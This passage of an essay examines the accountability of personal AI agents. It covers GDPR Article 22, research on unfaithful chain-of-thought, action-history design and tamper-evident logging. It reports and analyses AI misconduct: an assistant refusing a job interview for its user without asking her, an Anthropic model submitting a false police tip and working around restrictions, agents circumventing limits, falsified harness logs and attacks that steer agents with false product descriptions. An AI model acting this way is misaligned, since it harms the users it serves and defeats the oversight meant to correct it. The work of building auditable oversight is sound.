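The provider would reply that Article 22 covers organizations, such as banks and employers, that make decisions about people, whereas the assistant was acting for Ana. On this view, the refusal was her own decision, which she had delegated. Ana could answer that this leaves the gap in protection that worried the Court in *SCHUFA*. The recruiter knows only that she said no, so she has no one else to ask if the provider doesn't have to explain the refusal.

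If Article 22 did apply, the provider would also have to show that it was allowed to make the decision. It could argue that the refusal was necessary for the service Ana pays for, but that service hardly required declining an interview without asking her. Her permission to manage her mailbox probably isn't explicit consent to turn down jobs. If no exception applied, the refusal would be unlawful even if she never complained.

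The same could be true of many significant things that agents do unprompted, and a court might read Article 22 narrowly to avoid that result. But the rule would be fairly easy to comply with. If the assistant had asked Ana first and she had considered the offer, the decision wouldn't have been solely automated.

In the €30 case, suppose the assistant renewed Ana's policy at €312 and passed over an equivalent one at €282. The contract binds her for a year, so it literally has legal effects. The provider's best answer is that she approved the payment. If she approved it in two seconds, she might argue that she drew strongly on the assistant's recommendation, as the banks did on SCHUFA's score. But the banks were deciding about somebody else, whereas Ana was deciding for herself and could have looked at the prices.

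If the assistant bought the policy without asking, her argument from the wording of Article 22 would be stronger. A court might still consider the difference between the policies rather than the whole contract, and €30 a year is unlikely to be significant for most people. The right to a copy might get her the €282 quote, if the assistant opened that page, but not the reason for the choice.

That result is reasonable for one customer but less so for a million. If the provider earned a commission on the more expensive policy and its assistant made the same choice for a million users, those users would pay €30 million more in total. Probably none of them could use Article 15(1)(h) to find out why the assistant chose that policy.

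### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

If a court ordered the provider to explain the refusal, the easiest way to comply would be to ask the model. The model might write that it declined because Ana is happy in her current job. That answer would be concise and intelligible, but the explanation also has to describe what the system actually applied. A model asked months later has no record of the computation that led to the refusal, so its answer is a guess about the cause, even if it describes the actions correctly.

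The working notes from day 190 are better evidence because the model wrote them before it sent the refusal and they were part of its input when it sent it, though they still may not contain what drove the choice.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that are now well out of date. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

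The stored line about Ana's job got into the model's input in much the same way as those hints, though an exam question is much simpler than a mailbox. The line could have changed what the assistant did without appearing in the notes. It could also have appeared in the notes when something else had determined what the assistant did.

In *Verify Before You Commit*, a paper on AI agents, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research suggesting that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications rather than what determined the outcome. In their example, an agent correctly names a series of books, but only after assuming without checking that a phrase in the question came from one of them.

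Their remedy is to have the model draft several lines of reasoning, check them for six kinds of fault, such as circular reasoning and missing assumptions, and repair the faulty steps before the agent acts. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this method gave exactly correct answers to 43.7% of a set of multi-step questions, compared with 38.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 43.1% for a debate between several copies of the model.

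Yuan and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the available evidence supports each step, whether or not the step caused the action. A provider could use their method to make an assistant's notes better argued, and perhaps its choices more sensible, without making the notes a more accurate account of why it acted.

Better models may not solve this, because leading models are generally doing more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. In November 2026, Wang and others at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

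The provider could rerun the task with changed input and the email tool disconnected, rather than rely on the model's account. If the assistant declined the interview in 18 of 20 runs with the line about Ana's job, and in 2 of 20 without it, the provider could tell her that the line had made a refusal much more likely. Ana would then know which stored line to have corrected. This is close to what the CJEU suggested for credit scores.

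This result is evidence about the system's behaviour, and a court would have good reason to prefer it to a story about that behaviour. It doesn't prove what happened on day 190, because the assistant sometimes declined without the line too. Several stored facts might also have mattered together, and testing every combination would take far more runs.

To run the test properly, the provider needs the same version of the model and the exact input from day 190, including the stored memories and standing instructions. If it has deleted the input or retired the model, it can only report what the surviving records show. If those records are good enough, it could tell Ana that the line about her job was in the input, that she had given no instruction about job offers, and that the assistant didn't ask her.

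## What a faithful and readable action history contains

Ana's provider could give her even that limited answer only if its software had saved the right facts on day 190. No European rule that clearly applies to her assistant specifies which facts to save, so whoever designs her action history decides what it contains.

### The insurance renewal as one entry

A full entry for day 12 might look like this.

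| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | No. 694; day 12, 10:41 |
| Who acted | Ana's assistant; model version 4.1; harness version 88 |
| Authority | Ana's message at 10:02: "Renew my home insurance if the price hasn't gone up much." Ana approved the payment at 10:40, after seeing the price |
| Action and target | Renewed her home policy with the same insurer until day 377 |
| Data disclosed | To the insurer: name, address, policy number, and "no" to the question about claims in the past five years (copied from last year's form, not checked with Ana). To the insurer's payment company: card details |
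| Result | Insurer's confirmation number received at 10:41; charge on Ana's card on day 13 |
| Cost | €312, up 4.7% from €298; no commission to the provider |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, until day 26, with a refund for the unused days; after that, only at the end of the policy |
| Causes | Ana's message; the insurer's reminder on day 9; the quote the assistant opened at 10:31 |
| Later corrections | None |

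Software could fill in most of this from the trace while the task ran, but the authority field takes more thought. Shi and DiFranzo warn that without this field, technical access takes the place of delegated authority. Because the assistant was able to pay, it looks as if Ana had allowed it to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. The paper recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

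Ana's request didn't define "much", so the assistant had to interpret it. The entry includes last year's price so that she can see that interpretation and disagree with it. For the refusal on day 190, the same field would contain "permission to manage the mailbox; no instruction about job offers; Ana not asked", which is a large part of what she wants to know.

Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may click "yes" out of fatigue. An entry should therefore cite a particular approval or a standing permission that Ana knowingly gave, not the fact that she usually agrees.

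The times of the approval and the payment show which came first. If Ana had approved at 10:42, the record would show that she consented after the payment had already been made. The provider can use the model version to rerun the task, as it might for the refusal, and to find other customers' entries if that version turns out to have a fault.

The data field records where an answer came from and who received it. Here it shows that the assistant copied the "no" about past claims without asking Ana, which could matter in a dispute with the insurer.

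Wherever possible, an entry should take its result from the service the agent acted on. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), a participant asked an agent for a large latte. The agent's written reasoning described adding a large, but the cart held a medium. An entry based on the cart, rather than the reasoning, would have exposed the error. Some outcomes can't be confirmed. When the assistant emailed Ana's landlord, her email service could confirm that it had sent the message, but not that he had read it, so the entry should read "sent, no reply yet".

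Whether Ana can undo an action depends more on its consequences than on the software. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring a file doesn't retract a release that people have already downloaded, and that some actions can only be compensated for. Cancelling the trip to Porto might get Ana a refund for the hotel but not for the flights. The assistant can't unsend the email to the recruiter, though it could send a correction while the job is still open. The field therefore needs a deadline, or "can be undone" would mislead Ana if she first read it on day 241.

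A correction should be a new entry that links to the entry it corrects. If the insurer refunded €20 on day 40, the provider should add the refund and leave the €312 in place, because that was the price Ana approved.

The renewal took about 20 tool calls, most of which only loaded pages, so the designer also has to decide how much belongs in one entry. For *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a spreadsheet agent that worked in visible steps. Very small steps felt wordy and interrupted people's work, but steps that combined too many operations were hard to check. Their next version, PISTA, starts a new step when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and lists the smaller operations under it. By that rule, Ana would see one line for the renewal and could open it to see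 the 20 calls.

### Refusals, failed attempts and changes to memory

A history that lists only successful actions would leave out some of what Ana most needs to know. Suppose she asks the assistant to dispute a card charge and it declines because it isn't allowed to contact her bank. If she misses its reply, she may believe the dispute is under way while the bank's deadline passes. An entry marked "not done", with the reason, would give her a second chance to notice.

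The record should also show how broadly Ana meant each refusal. If she rejects a hotel in Porto, she may dislike that hotel or think every hotel at that price is too expensive. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction in the record, the assistant might propose a similar hotel the next day, or stop looking when she wanted it to continue.

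Inaction is harder to record. If the assistant had archived the recruiter's message without answering, a history of payments and sent messages would omit it. The log would still contain the archiving tool call, so the history should include any message that the assistant moved out of Ana's sight and that seemed to need an answer. The assistant could misjudge which messages needed one.

Failed attempts can have effects. A payment that times out may still have gone through, so an assistant that tries again could pay twice. An insurance application that ends in an error may already have given the insurer Ana's address and claims history. A run of blocked attempts followed by a success can also show that an agent found a way around a restriction, which nobody could see from the success alone.

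Users often miss failures as they happen. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who were new to AI agents as they used Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realize it had failed or blamed things like the security settings on their own computers.

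Changes to an agent's memory are the easiest to leave out of the history because they seem minor at the time. Storing "Ana is happy in her current job" cost no money, contacted nobody and was easy to reverse, but it may have lost her an interview months later. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory with its source, author, time, supporting evidence, any transformation of that evidence, confidence level and update history.

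When the assistant saves a memory, the history entry should show the user's original words beside the stored line. If Ana wrote "work's been fine lately" and the assistant stored that as a lasting fact about her, she could see at once that it had overstated what she said. When the assistant changes a memory, the history should keep the old version for as long as it keeps the records of actions that relied on that version.

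If Ana deletes a memory about her health, she wouldn't want the text to remain in her action history. As a compromise, the provider could erase the text but keep an entry showing that she deleted a memory and the date she did so. If a contract or payment had depended on the memory, the provider could ask her before erasing the text.

### Formats for linking entries

The trip to Porto might involve agents from three companies, so the links between entries need a format that all three companies' software can read. Two existing formats solve part of this problem.

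W3C PROV, published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium, is a general standard for describing where things came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as documents, activities are events that use or create them, and agents are the people, organizations or software responsible for the activities. In Ana's renewal, her message and the insurer's quote are entities. The payment is an activity that used both and generated another entity, the confirmation. The assistant is the agent that made the payment, and PROV can also record that it acted on behalf of another agent, Ana.

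Researchers call the resulting network a provenance graph. A program could start at the confirmation and follow the links back to the quote and to Ana's request, even if the entries were in different files or thousands of lines apart.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that engineers use to find out why software is slow or broken. It represents a task as a set of spans. A span is one operation with a start time, an end time and usually a parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to. The renewal would be one long span containing a shorter span for each model response and tool call. OpenTelemetry also has naming conventions for AI agents, so that different companies can label a model or a tool the same way.

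An engineer could see from the spans that the payment took seven seconds and that the login failed once, but not whether the quote had anything to do with the payment. One operation can follow another, or be part of the same task, without depending on it. Wang and colleagues leave order in time out of their list of relations for this reason.

They draw on both traditions and define nine relations for agents. Some, such as "use" and "generate", come from PROV. PROV has no counterpart to "support" and "contradict", which compare what two items mean. If Ana had told the assistant on day 150 that she was fed up with her job, a history with these relations could have marked the stored line as contradicted 40 days before the recruiter wrote.

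Someone still has to decide that two items contradict each other. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link by its origin. The software may have recorded the link directly, a person or model may have inferred it afterwards, or the agent may have declared it. For the refusal, the entry could have three separate links to the stored line:

| Link to "Ana is happy in her current job" | Origin | What Ana can conclude |
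|---|---|---|
| The line was in the model's input | Recorded by the harness | It could have influenced the refusal |
| Refusals were much more common in reruns with the line than without it | Inferred from a test | It probably did |
| The assistant gave the line as its reason | Declared by the agent | Very little without other evidence |

A single link labelled "cause" would hide the difference between them.

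The systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed fall well short of this. Few combine detailed links, several kinds of source and more than one use, such as auditing and repair. None of the memory systems fully handles conflicting memories or checks memories against evidence. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory, to outside effects and recovery. The descriptions of these systems also rarely mention protection against later editing, such as hashing or signing. The survey isn't exhaustive, and no independent second coder rated the systems, but a few disputed ratings wouldn't explain such widespread gaps.

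There is no agreed way to measure whether a trace is complete, since nobody can count the events that a system failed to record. The survey suggests running agents in a harness that records everything, then comparing an ordinary trace with that full record. A provider could do this before selling an assistant, but the test would cover only the kinds of task the provider included.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a developer with a limited budget keep step-level logs and spend the rest on the ability to replay a task and a consistent way of judging whether evidence supports a claim. This is good advice for Ana's provider, which would need the exact input from day 190, rather than a more detailed log, to rerun the refusal.

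### Different views for different readers

A record with all these links would be too much for Ana and more than the recruiter should see. Shi and DiFranzo propose linked views for users, developers, auditors and people affected by an action. For the refusal, the views might look like this.

| Reader | What the view contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The message, the recipient, the authority the assistant relied on, the linked memory, and what she can still change | Retry counts and timings |
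| Developer | The full model input and output, tool calls and errors | Ana's identity, unless the fault depends on it |
| Auditor | Model and harness versions, the permission rules in force, and whether the assistant should have asked Ana first | Ana's unrelated messages |
| Recruiter | The message they received, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible, and how to ask for a correction | Ana's memories and the rest of her mailbox |

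Liang and colleagues' study supports giving developers and users different views. Participants designing an agent for a coffee chain's website often thought customers would want little detail, but wanted much more themselves. One participant displayed only the names of the agent's actions, then asked it for items with oat milk. The agent opened one menu category after another, and the participant couldn't tell from the action names what its strategy was or whether it was working properly.

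The recruiter's view is the hardest to provide. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of the 63 documents they examined clearly described effects on third parties, but few gave those people notice or a way to challenge an action. The recruiter would need a reference number, perhaps at the bottom of the email, and an address to send it to. Ana might not want everyone she deals with to know that an assistant writes her messages. That is reasonable for a note about a boiler, but less so when the assistant has made a decision she never saw, because a recruiter who knew this might have replied "are you sure?"

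Shi and DiFranzo proposed these views but didn't test them on users. A company might put most of its effort into the developer's view, which helps it fix bugs, and little into Ana's.

### From 14,400 entries to 288

If Ana's assistant makes 60 tool calls a day, it makes 14,400 in 240 days. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take her 40 hours. If 2% are consequential, she could read those 288 in 48 minutes.

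The 2% is an assumption, and the real number would depend on who decided which actions to count. A provider that counted only payments and bookings might show Ana a few dozen entries, leaving out the email to the recruiter. If the provider counted every outgoing message and every form containing her name, she might see a thousand.

The provider is the obvious one to decide what the list includes, because it builds the screen, but it has some reason to prefer a short and reassuring list. It could also build the list from the actions that needed Ana's approval. That would be convenient, but it would be the wrong list for Ana because she already knows about the actions she approved.

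Leaving the choice to the model is no safer. The model that didn't ask Ana before declining an interview probably wouldn't show her the refusal either. Shi and DiFranzo similarly say that having the same model check an agent's work doesn't automatically make the check independent. Only four of their 63 documents clearly described an independent check.

Ana could write the rules herself, but they might not be very good. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote their own policies about consequences. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. The experiment tested blocking actions, not displaying them, but someone who doesn't foresee a harmful action when writing a rule to block it probably won't foresee it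 when choosing what to see.

A sensible arrangement would start with fixed rules about tools and destinations. The list would include every payment, message to another person, form that discloses personal data and accepted contract, regardless of the model's assessment. The model and Ana could add entries but not remove them. The list would get longer, but Ana could group routine entries, such as 30 identical delivery confirmations.

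Even a good filter would miss some consequential entries. Suppose it catches 95% of the 288 and wrongly includes 1% of the others. Ana would get 274 entries that matter and 141 that don't, and would be missing 14. The unnecessary entries would annoy her, but she could at least see them. She couldn't tell from the list that the 14 existed, and the entry about the recruiter could easily be one of them.

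Totals would help with this. If the screen showed that the assistant had sent 96 emails but listed only 95, Ana could ask to see the missing one. The harness can count sent emails without judging their importance.

The stored line about her job is a problem for any filter that sorts entries only once, when they happen. The line wasn't consequential by any ordinary test when the assistant saved it, but it became so on day 190. The software could follow the links back from each consequential action and add the entries it finds, so the memory would appear beside the refusal. This works only if the harness recorded which memories were in the input when the assistant acted.

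### How people use the records they have

In a small test, better presentation helped people find information in a trace. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight participants questions about what an agent had done on two research tasks. Each used the new interface, AgentGUI, for one task and an existing dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One dashboard score of 50% accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

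Zhao and colleagues tested their own software on a sample they call small and rather homogeneous. They also told participants where to find the relevant information in each interface, help that Ana would not have. Even with that help, participants using the better interface took a minute and a half per question and got about one answer in fourteen wrong.

PISTA, the spreadsheet agent, let people follow its work as it happened. Sixteen participants, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and another with an agent that made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. They completed about the same share of the work with each, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the other agent. But when asked what the agent had done and why, they gave an average of 4.4 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.9 after using the other agent.

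The visible steps improved people's understanding but did not clearly improve the spreadsheets. They may also have made some people less careful. One participant told Sabouri and colleagues that because they trusted PISTA more, they felt less need to check its work thoroughly. The design also requires the user to be present, but Ana has an assistant largely so that she doesn't have to be.

Users who are present while an agent works can still miss much of what it does. In the coffee study, 14 participants from one technology company built and ran ordering agents on a real website, with a real account. One ran the agent without the previews that highlighted each action on the page, and didn't realize it had added four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at checkout and found four. Many participants struggled to follow the website and the agent's messages at the same time, and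 half of them paused the agent to catch up. The first participant would probably have noticed the croissants by reading a plain list of the cart's contents before paying.

People also differ in how much they want to see. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome and colleagues found that some participants wanted only the final output, while others wanted progress reports to monitor the agent. One in the first group called the output "almost an overwhelming amount of information". But participants with either preference had trouble with the logs, because dense, uniform text hid the important moments. A short list with details underneath might suit both groups better than a choice between everything and nothing.

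Software practitioners say they are more diligent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9% reported reviewing the changes an agent had made and 67.0% reported checking its traces or logs. But reviewing other people's work is a normal part of a programmer's job, and a programmer can often test the result. Respondents may also overstate how much they check. In the interviews and the survey, scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Ana has no training in reading logs and, on an ordinary day, no reason to suspect that anything is wrong, so probably fewer than two-thirds of people in her position would check.

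### When nobody looks

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip had been marked as spam.

The case was one of several that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

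Some record of the tip presumably survived, because Anthropic could later identify the model and the website. With that record, the company could tell the police what had happened and change how it runs its tests. Without it, the tip might have remained unexplained spam. But the record didn't help the police in July. If an officer had taken the tip seriously, the investigation could have lost weeks before anyone at Anthropic looked at the record.

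A human employee may behave better because somebody might read the log, but relying on the same effect in a model would be unwise, since a model can't lose its job and may not take the log into account at all. A record of an AI agent's actions is useful mostly because someone can read it and act on it, and it becomes less useful the longer they take to do so. Ana had until day 26 to cancel her insurance, and the recruiter may have filled the interview slot within a week or two of day 190. By day 241, she could use her action history to find out what had happened, but it was too late to change either outcome.

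Anthropic has safety staff and a strong interest in finding such actions, and it still took two months. We can't expect Ana to do better by remembering to open a screen. The harness could instead check each action against a few rules as it happens. A form sent to a police website during a test and a message that turns something down in Ana's name without her instruction are both unusual enough to justify an immediate alert. The harness could detect the form from its destination alone, but detecting the refusal would require some judgement about what the message meant, so it would sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

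For everything else, the provider could send Ana the new entries once a week. Her 288 consequential entries average about eight a week, which she could read in under two minutes. She would have learned of the refusal by day 197, when an email to the recruiter might still have got her the interview.

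## How to show that a record has not been altered or cut

Suppose Ana had received these weekly lists and later asked for compensation over the lost interview. She and the provider might disagree about what a list contained, and each would need a way to show that nobody had changed the list.

### Who might falsify the record

An agent that writes its own log can misreport what it did. The provider runs the database and can edit it, and might want to if the assistant had spent more than Ana allowed. Ana could delete her approval of a purchase she now regrets. An intruder who used the assistant to read her mail would want to remove the entries that show it.

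The agent shouldn't write the only copy of its log. Having the harness write it is better, because the model can't easily edit it, but the log still has only one writer. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, which software can add to but not edit, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log.

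These records can have gaps even when no one means to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Faults of this kind left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records still looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably catch alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched records.

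### A chain of hashes

A hash is a short number that software computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, can produce about 10^77 different hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy rule shows why this helps. The software adds the amount in euros to the previous hash (0 for the first entry), squares the total and keeps the last three digits. Suppose Ana set a limit of €450 for the hotel in Porto, the assistant paid €480, and someone at the provider later changes the entry to €435.

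| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | After the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insurance, €312 | (0 + 312)² = 97,344 | 344 | (0 + 312)² = 97,344 | 344 |
| 2. Porto hotel, €480 | (344 + 480)² = 678,976 | 976 | (344 + 435)² = 606,841 | 841 |
| 3. Hotel refund, €390 | (976 + 390)² = 1,865,956 | 956 | (841 + 390)² = 1,515,361 | 361 |

If the falsifier changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 841 for the second entry, where the record still has 976. Replacing 976 with 841 makes the third entry's hash wrong, because it should now be 361. If the falsifier recalculates every hash to the end, the chain is internally consistent, and only someone who kept the original final hash, 956, can tell that it has changed. Engineers call that final hash the head of the chain, and it needs to be kept apart from the record.

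The toy rule has only 1,000 possible hashes, so it is easy to alter the record without changing its hash. For example, replacing €480 with €832 still gives the hash 976. With SHA-256, nobody could find such an alteration in practice.

Mixing a secret key into each hash makes rewriting harder still, because nobody without the key can compute a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on ten-entry logs, and the check detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. But in these tests the logs were accurate when written and were altered only afterwards. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify the record as it wrote it, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

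### Signatures, and why someone else should keep a copy

A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the provider signed the head 956 and sent it to Ana, then later produced a chain ending in 361, she would have the signature on 956 as evidence against the provider.

If Ana hadn't kept the head, the signature would be much less useful, because the provider could rewrite the chain and sign the new head with the same key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. Ana probably wouldn't want to save the head every day, but her email service would keep a copy if the provider put the current head in each weekly message.

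### Proving one entry among 14,400

Suppose the insurer wants proof of entry 694, the renewal on day 12. With a chain, Ana would have to supply the 13,706 entries after it, or at least a hash of each, so that the insurer could recompute the chain up to its head.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each one, combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another, and then combines those into a single hash called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the record, Ana supplies that entry, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The insurer computes the root from these and compares the result with a copy of the root it trusts.

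Two hashes are therefore enough for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Thirteen hashes cover 8,192 entries and 14 cover 16,384, so a proof for one of Ana's 14,400 entries takes about 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. The insurer doesn't see any of her other entries, which matters when they include her doctor's letters.

A similar short proof shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one. If Ana had saved the root on day 100, she could check on day 240 that the provider had only added entries since.

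### What agent nonrepudiation requires

Nonrepudiation is an older term from computer security for making it impossible to deny credibly that one did something. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define a version for AI agents. It starts with a designation D, a rule that selects which actions need an entry. For every executed action x_k that D selects, the record must contain an entry e_k that binds together three things:

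- the identity α_k of the agent that performed the action;
- the content (ι_k, ω_k), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the position of the action in the order of the session.

If anyone, including the agent or the company running it, later denies or alters any of the three, a verifier will reject the record and locate the altered entry.

Their own software, K-Veritas, does this with a hash chain. Each link is ℓ_j = Hash(e_j ‖ ℓ_{j−1}), where ‖ joins two pieces of data. An outside server signs an opening entry that contains D, so nobody can narrow the rule later, and signs the last link when the session closes. The server receives only hashes, which don't reveal what the agent did.

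The definition also requires a record of every selected action. Keita and Homan call a record complete by construction when the software prevents a selected action from taking effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log what it does isn't enough, since a bug could let it act and skip the entry. An entry written before a payment can't contain the insurer's confirmation, so a provider would probably need one entry for the attempt and another for the result. If the result were missing, the record would still show the attempt.

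The definition covers only what D selects, so if D didn't select emails, a system could meet it and still have no entry for the refusal. Keita and Homan also accept that their software can't detect when a compromised operating system feeds it false data, and that anyone who stole the server's signing key could sign anything.

### A recorder on the user's own computer

PunkGo, software Zhang built to support the proposed right to history, runs as a separate process on the user's machine. Zhang calls it a kernel because the agent's actions have to go through it to reach the permanent record. For each action, it checks whether the agent has permission for the target and enough left in its activity budget, a limit that stops one agent from flooding the log. It then adds an entry for the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash.

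The user can also require approval for chosen actions. PunkGo then records the request, holds the action and records the answer. If the request is rejected, PunkGo still charges the agent 20% of the action's cost to discourage repeated requests.

On a desktop PC, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to record an action, depending on its type, and could record about 400 actions a second. Ana's assistant makes 60 tool calls a day, so recording them would take less than a tenth of a second a day. With 10,000 entries, a proof took 19 milliseconds to produce and contained the expected 14 hashes. However, the software loads every hash in the log to produce one proof, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. Ana's log would reach that size in about four and a half years.

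To test whether tampering could be detected, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed the third of five entries directly in the database. The entry no longer matched its stored hash, and its proof failed. In another test, an agent attempted 15 permitted actions and five forbidden ones. PunkGo recorded the 15 and blocked the five without recording them. Zhang chose this deliberately, but a user reading the log wouldn't see that the agent had tried to exceed its permissions.

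The more serious limits concern who controls the machine and what the agent reports. Someone with administrator rights can stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree, and on a home computer that person is usually the user. To convince her insurer, Ana would need to have published the root somewhere she doesn't control.

PunkGo also leaves the agent to run each command and then submit an account of the result. It checks the format of that account but not whether it is true. PunkGo relies on other software to confine the agent, so an agent could apparently run a command and never submit an account of it. PunkGo does record every permitted action that reaches it and is within budget, but that falls short of completeness by construction as Keita and Homan define it.

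### A separate signer with outside witnesses

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) deals with this by making the recorder necessary for the action. The authenticator is a separate program that holds the agent's login keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The model never has the keys, so it can't log in to the email service or the insurer's site without the authenticator.

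Ana would first sign a mandate listing the services the assistant may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. She would sign it with a passkey, a login that uses a fingerprint or face scan instead of a password. Before the assistant acts, the authenticator checks the mandate, gets Ana's approval if necessary, and signs or rejects the request. The harness supplies the service's address, so a misled model can't obtain a signature for the wrong site.

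Each time the authenticator signs or refuses, it writes an entry listing the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and the outcome. Unlike PunkGo, it keeps a record of blocked attempts. It signs the entries with a key used only for records, and links them in a hash chain.

Every signature the authenticator sends to a service also carries the current head of the chain. The insurer, the airline and the email service would each have a copy of a different head, and the authenticator would also occasionally register heads with a public log. A provider could rewrite day 60 undetectably only by changing the copies at every service the assistant had used since then. This protection works only if somebody collects and compares the copies.

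The authenticator also sends a signed heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is still running. If an administrator switches the authenticator off, the missing heartbeats reveal a gap, but not what the agent did during it. Actions that need no login, such as editing a file on the same computer, don't pass through the authenticator, and it labels any entries about them as reports from the harness.

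Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so no one has measured its speed or how often it would catch anything. On most desktop computers, the check on which program is requesting a signature is software that an administrator can defeat. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. The entry records only what the authenticator allowed, so Ana would still need the insurer's confirmation to know that the renewal went through.

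### Purchase evidence that other companies hold

Payment systems are already moving towards records held by several parties. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a standard, introduced by Google, that requires an agent to have signed mandates to buy something. The merchant signs the final offer, and two mandates each include a hash of that offer. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can attach the payment approval to a different purchase.

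If Ana is present, she approves the finished purchase on a screen that no language model controls. If she is away, she approves limits beforehand, such as "renew my home insurance for at most €320", and the agent signs the final mandates within those limits. The merchant and the payment companies should refuse a renewal at €350.

Each mandate leads to a signed receipt. In a dispute, the merchant may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, while the card network, the payment processor or the company that issued the payment details may be able to supply the other mandate and its receipt. Ana's provider could therefore lose or alter its copies without destroying the evidence. But AP2 lets others decide how long anyone must keep these documents and how a customer can get them.

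Signed mandates are also only as reliable as the information the agent saw before anyone signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one configuration. An attacker can use a false product description to lead the agent to put the wrong item in the cart. The agent or user then validly signs for that item, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. The researchers found no complete public deployment to test, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they had built. Mandates also work only where a merchant has adopted them (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026).

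No payment standard would have covered the email to the recruiter. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes similar receipts for any service an agent uses. The service would sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Ana could then have found the refusal through her email service's receipt, without trusting the assistant or its provider. Her sent folder already serves some of this purpose, as long as the assistant can't delete from it.

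### What an intact record leaves open

Hashes and signatures can show that the entries are the same ones somebody committed to earlier, but not that the writer included everything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limit with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails a and b, both with valid permission. In the other, it also sends c without permission and leaves c out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the log can distinguish them. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is valid in both cases.

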